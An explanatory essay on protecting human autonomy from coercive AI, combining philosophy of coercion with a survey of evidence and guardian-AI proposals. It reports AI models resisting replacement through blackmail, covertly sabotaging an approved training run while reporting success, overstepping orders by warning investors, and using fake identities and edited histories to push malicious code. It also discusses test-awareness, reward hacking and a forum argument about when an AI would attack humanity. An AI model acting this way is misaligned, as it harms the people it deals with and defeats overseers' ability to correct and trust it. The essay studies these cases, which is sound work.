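# Designing AI to protect human autonomy from coercion by other AI systems

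## What is autonomy, and how does coercion take it away?

A protective AI is an AI system whose main objective is to preserve people's freedom to choose. A few researchers and forum writers have proposed building one. Part of its job would be to protect that freedom from coercive AI, meaning systems that threaten, manipulate or overpower people, either on their own or at someone's direction. The proposals draw on centuries of moral and political philosophy about what freedom is and what takes it away, and on recent attempts in computer science to turn some of those ideas into quantities a machine can calculate. Most tests so far have run in small simulated worlds.

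An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. In a hypothetical case, an agent working inside a company's network finds an employee's emails to a clinic about an illness she has told nobody at work about. It writes to her that unless she sends it the administrator password by five o'clock, all her colleagues will receive the emails. She sends the password. Nobody touched her or lied to her, and she knew exactly what she was doing. Her freedom has still been compromised, but explaining how takes some care.

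### The two parts of autonomy

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity for self-governance and divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that the beliefs, values and motives a person acts on are her own, and not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options, ones that make a practical difference to her life. An AI system can damage either part without damaging the other. A social media feed that pushes conspiracy theories changes what its readers believe without removing any of their options. A biased algorithm that keeps a patient from getting health care leaves her aims unchanged but takes away the means to pursue them. In the password case, only the employee's agency is damaged. She still wants to keep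 her illness private and her employer's systems safe, but she can no longer do both.

Authenticity is harder to check. Prunkl cites a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire or decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. She argues that watching what users do therefore cannot settle whether a system manipulates them, and that someone has to ask whether they endorse their decisions once they have had a chance to think. This is difficult for any machine that has little information about people except their behaviour.

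*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) uses a broader model of autonomy that includes respect from others, self-respect and outside resources such as money and information. It also distinguishes human autonomy from the engineering sense of the word, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it runs without anyone steering it. Human autonomy requires more, including the capacity to weigh reasons and to refuse one's own impulses. A person can therefore have plenty of options and still fall short of it, for instance by choosing on a whim or deferring blindly to an authority. Freedom of choice, the range of outcomes a person can bring about by choosing, is only part of autonomy, though it is the part the formulas are meant to measure. Some options also matter more than others. In an example Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow, a red light interferes with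 a driver but hardly affects her autonomy, whereas a ban on her religion would affect it gravely.

### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a credible threat to make them worse off if they refuse. The philosopher Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a physical kind, which works on the body (a shove, a prison cell), from a volitional kind, which arranges a person's situation so that she must act to avoid harm. Most modern discussion of the volitional kind starts from an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. His account, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, has six conditions, and the password case meets them all:

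- The agent aims to stop the employee from keeping the password to herself.
- It communicates a claim to her.
- According to the claim, if she keeps the password the agent will do something that makes keeping it less desirable to her than giving it up.
- She finds the claim credible.
- She does not keep the password.
- Part of her reason is to make the publication less likely.

The fourth condition concerns what she believes. An agent without a copy of the emails could still coerce her if she thought it had one. The fifth is more contentious. If she had refused and taken the consequences, Nozick would say that the agent had only attempted coercion. Most theorists agree with him, according to Kiener, but others, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique, whether or not it works. The second view looks more useful for protecting people, because the employee's options changed when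 the message arrived, and whether she gave in may have depended on her mood that day.

Threats and offers both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." A threat would leave the person worse off than some reference situation, called the baseline, if she declines, and an offer would not. The test compares the baseline with whichever of the two outcomes the person likes less. For the employee, that outcome is a refusal followed by publication. People can ordinarily refuse to share a password without being harmed, so the agent has made a threat. A travel agent's customer who declines to pay gets no holiday, but people do not ordinarily get free holidays, so the travel agent has made an offer.

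This works while everyone agrees on what is ordinary, but it fails in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is a welcome offer compared with the expected course of events, but a threat compared with the morally required one, in which the slave is never beaten. Similarly, suppose the agent has published some of the employee's private emails every Friday for a year, whatever she did, and now proposes to skip a week in return for the password. A protective system that learned what is normal from the company's records alone would classify this as an offer, and would be more confident the longer the abuse had gone on.

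Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the moral and expected baselines differ. The slave prefers the moral one, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr asked why, if preference decides the hard cases, it should not decide all of them. An employer who says "work or I will dismiss you" would then be coercing a worker who would rather be paid for doing nothing. The expected baseline also causes problems where no injustice is involved. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but has only made them a poorer offer.

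Alan Wertheimer, the leading defender of the moral baseline, holds that a proposal coerces when it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be (often because it would violate her rights) and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. This works for the slave and the Friday emails. But a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" makes a legitimate threat, so on a strict moral reading he coerces nobody, which many philosophers find hard to believe. Blackmail is also difficult. If the emails instead showed the employee falsifying her expenses, reporting her would be proper and she would have no right to the agent's silence, so the agent's proposal would not count as a threat under the moral baseline alone. Kiener reports that some theorists fix this by adding that a proposal is also illegitimate when it ties a legitimate act to a demand that should not be attached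 to it.

David Zimmerman argued that an offer also coerces if the person making it is actively keeping the other from something better, as when an employer on a remote island pays a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat to leave. An AI agent would fit this pattern if it cut the employee off from the company's help desk and then offered to restore her lost files in exchange for the password. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly notes that in such cases the interference coerces her more than the offer does.

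No baseline is generally accepted. Anyone who builds a coercion detector will have to pick one, and that choice determines which victims the detector can identify.

### Other ways to take a choice away

The employee made a choice, but she was less free because the threat took away an option she had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a gunman who demands your money or your life. Before the threat you could keep both, and now you can keep only one. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes a penalty attached to an option X as replacing it with a worse option, X-minus. In the employee's case, the threat replaced "keep the password" with "keep the password and lose the secret".

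Pettit distinguishes three hindrances: replacement, removal and misrepresentation. In removal, the agent leaves the employee nothing to decide, for example by copying the password off her laptop or locking her out of her account. This is direct interference, and it would be force if done to her body. Misrepresentation leaves her options unchanged but deceives her about them, as when a forged message from the IT department asks her to confirm the password for a routine upgrade.

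Manipulation is close to deception but not identical to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren, following Daniel Susser and colleagues, distinguish it from coercion on the grounds that a coercer changes someone's options but leaves her reasoning alone, while a manipulator interferes with the reasoning, typically through a hidden influence that exploits a weakness. An agent that had worked out how anxious the employee is to please could get the password from her by flattering her and sending its requests late at night, without a threat or a false statement. The harm is to her authenticity. Real attempts will often mix the methods, as when a bluffing blackmailer both deceives and threatens.

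One party can dominate another without doing anything to them. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy (named after the Roman republic and its heirs), which equates freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a kind one. He imagines a choice between open doors, any of which a doorkeeper could shut at his own discretion. Anyone who walks through a door does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. The tradition's standard example of domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. Suppose the agent has read everything in the employee's mailbox and could publish it whenever it liked, but has never mentioned it. A log of the agent's actions would show nothing wrong, but if she knows what it has, she will hesitate to file a complaint about the agent.

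Philosophers disagree about whether software can dominate or coerce people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and his allies hold that only agents can dominate, meaning beings able to act intentionally on beliefs and desires, while other writers extend the idea to whole systems. A recent example is a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who cannot contest it. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group behind it. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that present AI systems are moral agents and say they can at most "quasi-coerce". On their view, a machine has no duty to leave people's autonomy alone, but it ought to be built to do so, much as a clock ought to show the time, and the duties fall on its designers and users. This distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but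 it matters much less to the employee, whose options are the same whether a person or a machine sent the message.

### Paternalism

Helping her can be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because one believes she will benefit. Suppose a protective AI monitors outgoing mail and blocks the employee's reply to keep her from sending the password. The AI has interfered with her either way, but it has acted paternalistically only if its purpose was to spare her something she would regret, rather than to guard the company's servers.

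Soft and hard paternalism differ over whether to interfere with informed choices. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and an onlooker cannot warn him because he does not understand the onlooker's language. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until it was clear whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) states that on the soft view, interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. In the office example, a soft intervention might delay the reply for a minute and tell the employee that the agent's copy of the emails no longer exists. A hard one would block the password even if she knew all the facts and still wanted to send it.

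Threats make this line harder to draw than it is in the bridge example, and much of the argument over justified intervention depends on whether a choice made under threat is voluntary. Thomas Aquinas thought that fear of violence does not make an act involuntary, and Thomas Hobbes held that even promises extorted by fear could bind. If they were right, the employee's decision to pay is her own, and blocking it is hard paternalism. If coerced choices count as involuntary, a soft paternalist may block nearly anything a person does under threat, including the option she has judged the least bad. An AI that blocked the employee's reply for this reason would leave her to face the publication the blackmailer threatened. An AI that stopped the blackmailer instead would not be acting paternalistically towards her.

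### Policies, world models, objectives and constraints

Describing what either AI does requires four terms from computer science. A world model is a system's internal representation of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, and their likely results. An objective is a quantity the system tries to increase. A policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A constraint is a limit it must not cross while pursuing its objective.

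Suppose the blackmailing agent's objective gives it 10 points for getting the password, and its world model predicts that a polite request works 5% of the time and a threat 80%. The request has an expected score of 0.5 and the threat a score of 8, so a policy that always picks the higher score sends the threat, with no malice involved. If the designers add a penalty of 3 points for frightening people, the threat still scores 5, and the agent still sends it. A constraint against threats instead removes the threat from the agent's options before any scores are compared.

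An AI system could be designed to increase human autonomy, or to pursue other goals without reducing it. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the second option when they say that a machine, whatever its main aim, ought not to pursue that aim in ways that harm human autonomy.

### Refraining and protecting

That rule would have stopped the blackmailing agent, but it would not have made any other system help the employee. Suppose the company also runs an AI scheduling assistant that handles the same mail and has never threatened anybody. It passes the blackmail message along to her inbox with a reminder set for five o'clock. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's terms, the assistant has respected her autonomy, because it met its negative requirements, but has also neglected it, because it did nothing to support her. The duty not to coerce people is separate from the duty to stop others from coercing them, and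 a system can fully satisfy the first by doing nothing.

Protection requires much more. The assistant would have to distinguish the threat from the ordinary firm requests in an office inbox, which raises the dispute about baselines again. It would also need a way to stop an agent that would otherwise continue, and that may itself involve coercion. Immanuel Kant defended the state's use of force against wrongdoers as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom. Laws against theft work this way, since the threat of jail closes one option to thieves and opens many to everyone else. So a protective AI under an absolute constraint against coercion could not warn the agent's owner that it will cut off his access unless he calls the agent off.

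John Locke, however, argued that people who submit to one absolute ruler to escape many petty aggressors may end up worse off, because a man who commands a hundred thousand others is more to be feared than a hundred thousand men acting singly. To stop the blackmail reliably, the protective AI would have to read the company's mail and be able to shut down other people's programs, and it could use both powers against the employee too.

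## Have AI systems coerced or manipulated people?

The password case is hypothetical, but in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models would attempt similar blackmail. The leading models of the time usually did. Newer Claude models do not, at least in that test. There is less evidence about real people, and it shows deception and public shaming more clearly than threats.

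### Staged tests

Fortune (2025) reported that the model worked inside a fictional company, where it learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its responses. They built the scenario to leave only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

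These figures measure how often a model makes a threat when the test's designers have removed nearly every other option, so they are a poor estimate of how often an AI office assistant would make one. They also depend on how the instructions are worded. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a study of small models, added three lines to the instructions saying, in effect, that all strategies were acceptable. The blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% for Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. Three other small models stayed at or near zero whatever the instructions, so permissive wording seems to matter only for a model that already has some tendency to blackmail.

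According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, so the 2025 rates no longer apply to recent Claude models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason through ethical problems, reports a small replication on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models did not take the harmful action in any of the 48 responses, although some responses in the blackmail scenario hit a length limit before the model had finished refusing. The paper cautions that developers have had plenty of time to prepare for such a widely published scenario, and that a real test would need less public ones.

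How much the zeros mean depends on how Anthropic got them. In the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations, with almost no cases where the model used tools to act. They think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. They first tried training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant did the right thing. Across three tests, including the blackmail one, this only reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and so did training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas.

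The advice result is encouraging because those conversations look nothing like the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors, even though it scored near zero on blackmail. There is also some evidence that it behaved well partly because it recognised the test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

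That last figure comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models. They wrote simulated workplaces, had an auditing AI play the people in them, and kept adjusting the scenarios until a failure occurred. Their rates are therefore evidence that a behaviour recurs, but poor evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

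One of their cases comes close to manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a safety result. The assistant found an older test that contradicted the result and told the managers, who said to drop the matter. After the company published anyway, the assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it had described in its private reasoning as "scared but possibly willing to act". It told her it would not ask her to be a whistleblower and warned her about the risk to her job. But it also gave her the evidence, kept her informed of how outsiders were relying on the false result, and told her the files might soon disappear. She eventually published a post that the assistant had helped her word to look like an innocent question.

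The researchers had told the auditing AI never to suggest going outside the company, so the idea came from the assistant. Whether the assistant manipulated Jenny is debatable. She often started the conversations herself, and the researchers saw moral conflict rather than calculation in the assistant's reasoning. If the assistant pressured her, it did so through what it chose to tell her and when. The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of steering automatically, so there is no rate for it. They did count leaks by the models themselves, and no model leaked the information in more than 3 of 20 runs.

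Deception of the people in charge was easier to measure. In another simulation, a project lead approved a training run that the AI agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate, and interfered openly in 8 more. The researchers found only one covert case among the other eleven models, although several often intervened and told the team. A lead who receives a false success report believes her decision has taken effect when the agent has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, so it is harder to predict what it would do in a real company.

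### Incidents with real people

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution that was clearly the work of an AI. According to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the account behind it seemed to run on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent broad permissions and tools. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for his supposed prejudice. Shambaugh wrote, in a summary reprinted in *Malicious AI* by the security writer Schneier (2026), that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Lynch and colleagues also call it an attempt to coerce him.

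The attack does not clearly meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, because a blackmailer withholds harm in exchange for compliance, whereas this agent published first. It would count as a threat if Shambaugh had reason to expect further attacks for as long as he refused.

It is also uncertain how far the agent acted alone. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that nobody can call it autonomous without seeing its instructions. Judging by the title of a later post by Shambaugh, listed in the AI Incident Database (a public record of harms involving AI), the operator came forward. The agent may still have written the attack without being asked to. The case is good evidence that an AI agent put public pressure on a named person, but weak evidence that it did so on its own initiative.

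The second incident is much better documented because it happened during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. That means Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, though most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one agent.

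The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

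Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs with correct instructions. AISI also says the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agent knew that the people were real. The answer matters for predicting future cases, because an agent that thought it was playing a game might behave differently if it knew that real people were involved.

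AISI describes no threat in its account of the main behaviours. In Pettit's terms, the agent misrepresented the maintainer's options without replacing any of them. He could still reject the code without penalty, but the agent had invented the people urging him to accept it. The details come almost entirely from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but says it intends to arrange an independent review.

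### Measured persuasion

An AI may not need a fake identity to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information, and compared every result with a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

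| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement beyond control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the last row, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters.

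The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers raised it by 6.6.

None of this is coercion, because participants could end the conversation after the second exchange and keep the pound, and nobody threatened to make them worse off if they disagreed. The AI changed only what they thought of their options. If a system treated every successful argument as an attack on autonomy, it would also have to protect people from teachers and election leaflets.

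It is harder to say whether this was manipulation. The AI's lead seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made (about 37 per conversation, against 12 when the researchers slowed it down), which counts against manipulation because giving people reasons normally engages their judgement. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave readers less opportunity to think of objections. Where the claims were false, the result is closer to deception, even if the model did not intend to deceive.

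Most of the AI's effect on attitudes wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also paid volunteers texting with strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. The experiments do not show what happens when someone talks every day to an assistant that could advance its own goals, or its owner's, by changing that person's beliefs. This seems the more important case for anyone designing a protective AI.

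### Acting unprompted and acting for someone

In the blackmail test and the AISI incident, nobody asked the AI to threaten or deceive a person, whereas the researchers in the persuasion experiments instructed every model to persuade. If any kind of influence counts, the evidence is much stronger for AI acting on instructions. It comes from thousands of randomised conversations, while the evidence for AI acting without being asked comes from ten runs and a disputed blog post. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

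These studies offer little evidence either way on coercion itself. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote, but a single transcript doesn't show how often this happens. In their fraud scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records for him in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Some models evidently will help a user deceive other people, and they might be just as useful to a blackmailer. In a few runs, a model instead used the founder's laptop to warn the investors, without his permission and after he had told it to stop.

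Developers will usually want to fix an AI that threatens people unasked, as Anthropic did with the blackmail. But if an AI pressures people because its user told it to, it is doing what that user wants, and the developer has to decide which requests it should refuse. This gives developers power of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive AI, the companies that supply it can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

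## Who has proposed an AI whose main aim is human freedom?

Few people have proposed an AI whose main aim is human freedom, and the most explicit proposals are informal posts on internet forums. The better-known designs for a protective AI have another main aim, such as preventing a catastrophe or serving a customer, and protect freedom only as a side effect or within limits. Among researchers, the main exceptions are Heitzig and Potham, who express human power as a mathematical quantity for an AI to increase, and Mitelut and colleagues, who want AI systems to preserve people's agency.

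The proposals differ in whom they protect and how. One powerful AI could guard everybody, developers could build the same freedom objective into every powerful AI, or each person could have their own defender. In the password case, the choice among these designs determines who controls the system that reads the employee's mail.

### One guardian for everyone

In the magazine essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) makes the fullest case for a single guardian. He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more damage with less money and skill, and that people will be unable to keep watch over them. He proposes an AI "nanny" to keep order until humanity works out how to create far more intelligent machines safely. It would be smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have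 access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge number of robots, and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The nanny's built-in goals include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages, and preventing any technology that would stop it from pursuing its other goals, but they don't include freedom. The closest thing to it is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. That might stop the nanny from imposing a curfew on everyone, but it offers little to a single employee whose problem most people have never heard of.

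In the password case, the nanny could see the blackmail message the moment it arrived and shut the agent down. It's unclear whether it would, because an agent that blackmails one office worker doesn't obviously threaten any of the nanny's goals. The nanny would also know about her illness and everybody else's.

Nobody would control Goertzel's proposed AI once it was running. He wants it to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals, but he admits that it could misinterpret that instruction too. He answers the worry that someone will spot a fatal flaw just after the launch with only "Oops." Launching the AI would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without anybody's permission. Goertzel agrees that the idea is odious, but he thinks the same of government, which he believes people need anyway.

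LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, an entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a nanny is much easier, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while redesigning its own mind. That does remove one hard problem, but he concedes that nobody can specify the goals perfectly, and a nanny with a mistake in its goals would already control the robots. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a version of his argument published in an academic journal, also considers a nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

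Two other guardians come from *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark that describes 12 possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence that prevents anyone from creating another one, while interfering as little as it can. The "protector god" is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful. It maximises human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their lives, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark offered these as futures to think about, and IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* notes that he asked people to vote online for their favourite.

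The gatekeeper would not help the employee unless the blackmailer was becoming a superintelligence. The protector god might crash the blackmailing agent at five minutes to five and let her think it was a software fault. She would keep both her secret and the password, a better result than most of the other proposals can offer. But she would be relying on a hidden power to decide which of her problems were worth solving. In Pettit's terms, her doors would be open, but they would have a doorkeeper she didn't know about. Both scenarios also assume a superintelligence that nobody can overrule and that happens to have the right goal.

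*Optimizing for Agency?*, a short question posted on the same forum, describes a guardian whose goal really is freedom. After taking over, a superintelligence would maximise the options open to every intelligent being, including animals. It would help people do whatever they wanted, but prevent them from reducing anyone else's agency. If one person wanted a house in a field and another wanted the field left alone, it would get them to negotiate, perhaps over a different site. It couldn't manipulate either of them, because the post counts manipulation as a loss of agency.

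This guardian would stop the blackmailer, since the threat takes away one of the employee's options. Problems arise when the AI has to judge what counts as agency. Under the post's proposal, the AI could step in when it decides that someone has lost her agency to an addiction, which gives it authority over choices she may regard as her own. The post acknowledges that agency is hard to define, and that such an AI might not let people sleep or die because both reduce their agency.

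### One objective for every AI

*Freedom Is All We Need* is another informal forum post, whose author says they are not a professional AI safety researcher. It claims that all superintelligent AIs should share a single objective, whatever that objective is. It separately claims that the objective should be how free people feel.

The case for a single objective is that conflicting objectives could push a hostile AI to attack humanity sooner. If an AI had a 95% chance of overthrowing humanity today and a 99% chance in 50 years, it would lose little by waiting, because it doesn't age. But if rival AIs with different objectives had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, its chance of surviving for 50 years would be about 61%. Its chance of succeeding if it waited would then fall to about 60%, so it would do better to attack now. The 1% figure is only an illustration. The post therefore proposes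 that every superintelligence have the same objective and the power to prevent any with a different one, which could include destroying AIs that refuse to reveal their source code.

One reader doubted that an AI would need centuries to improve its odds, since it could build its secret bases and robot army much faster. The author replied that near-certainty would be slow to reach because the world is too chaotic for even a superintelligence to predict, and that a couple of hundred years is short compared with the remaining life of the universe. The reply is a good reason to think near-certainty is hard to reach, but a weaker reason to think that waiting provides it. If an AI can get from 95% to 99.99% in a year by building more robots, the absence of rivals delays it by only a year.

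The reader also thought that humans would probably go through a stage of being an annoyance that was safe to remove, after they stopped being too dangerous to attack and before they stopped being an obstacle at all. The author called this an excellent point and claimed only that a shared objective would give humanity more time. But somebody would have to choose the objective and get every developer to adopt it, and the author accepts that there would be only one chance to get it right. After that, the AIs would act together as a guardian, with the same power over everyone that Goertzel's nanny would have.

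For the objective itself, the post defines freedom as the extent to which a person is able to exercise their values. It conjectures that people's feeling of freedom adds up all their values, including unconscious ones, and weights each by its importance to them. Each person would get a score from 0 to 1 for how free they feel, and the AI would maximise the sum:

Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a person's score and w is a weight that rises with age up to a certain point, so children count, but less than adults. The AI could collect the scores by asking people from time to time how free they feel on a scale of 1 to 10. It could also ask them to divide 100 points among the things they value. The total would need an adjustment for population size, since otherwise the easiest way to raise it would be to create more people. The author prefers a sum to an average because an average rises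 when a person with a low score dies, which could give the AI a reason not to cure her.

Several restrictions limit how the AI may raise the total. It must answer questions truthfully. It may not do certain things, such as harming a person or separating loved ones without their consent, no matter how much the total would rise. If it can't avoid making someone less free, it must make others freer by several times as much. The post also suggests giving a score of zero to anyone coerced into voting a certain way, which would give the AI a reason to prevent such coercion.

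Suppose the employee would rate her freedom at 0.8 on an ordinary day and at 0.4 after the blackmail message. The AI could recover the lost 0.4 by stopping the blackmailer, so the score works as intended here, but only because she knows about the threat. If the agent had secretly copied the password, or had read her emails and not yet mentioned it, she would still report 0.8. Her only control over the AI would be the answers she gives it, which would count alongside those of everyone else on Earth.

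Because the score measures a feeling, the AI can raise it by changing either the employee's situation or the employee herself. Stopping the blackmailer returns her score to 0.8. Persuading her that privacy is overrated, or secretly giving her a drug that makes her feel free, might raise it to 0.9 while the blackmail continued. An AI that only maximised the total would choose the drug. The author recognises this problem, which AI researchers call reward hacking, where a system raises a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

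The honesty rule is the author's main defence against it. If people suspected that the AI had drugged them or put them in a simulation, they could ask. The AI would have to tell them, and their scores would drop.

This makes secret tampering riskier for the AI without ruling it out. The employee won't ask unless she suspects something, and the drug may keep her from suspecting. Even a truthful answer might not lower her score, because someone who feels wonderfully free may not mind learning that a drug is the reason. The rule also doesn't prevent persuasion, since an AI could talk her out of caring about her privacy using only true statements. The author concedes that rules such as honesty are hard to write into an AI and are themselves open to reward hacking. The list of prohibited actions could ban drugging people, but then her protection would depend on the list, and the score would still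 reward the AI for finding whatever the list left out.

A second set of objections concerns the scores. People might report how satisfied they are instead of how free they feel, and the author accepts that this is a real weakness. One person's freedom to bring something about can also conflict with another's freedom to prevent it. The author expects compromises in which each person perhaps gets 70% of what they value at first, and more as the AI finds better solutions. A reader suggested that an AI with perfect surveillance could let people do as they liked and step in just before any crime. The author answered that they would not feel free under perfect surveillance.

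The reader also imagined a person who wants something on Monday and complains on Tuesday about its consequences. The author replied that the AI should put its effort where the return is greatest, so this person should get less help until their wishes become more consistent. A bad implication of this rule is that the AI might help victims of coercion last, because rescuing the employee from a determined blackmailer could take far more effort than making a contented person slightly happier with their day.

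### A defender for each person

The third approach gives people AI systems that work for them. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) propose an early version, "AI guardians", in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, an opinion piece in a computing magazine. They argue that AI systems keep learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines faster than any person can follow, so other AI systems will have to oversee them. For example, a "monitor" in a self-driving car would make sure the car didn't learn to speed by copying other drivers. An "enforcer" would warn a military contractor whose computers kept getting hacked and, if the contractor ignored the warning, alert its clients or suspend its clearance.

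Most of these guardians would answer to owners, programmers, courts or the police, and only indirectly to the people an AI might harm. The employee's company could attach a monitor to the blackmailing agent, and the monitor would presumably stop the blackmail because it was illegal. One kind of guardian, the "ethics bot", which the pair had already described in an academic journal, follows its user's values. It works out her moral preferences from her past behaviour, including what is on her own computers, and uses them to guide the machines she owns. But it can't control anyone else's agent, so the employee's ethics bot would be little use against the one blackmailing her.

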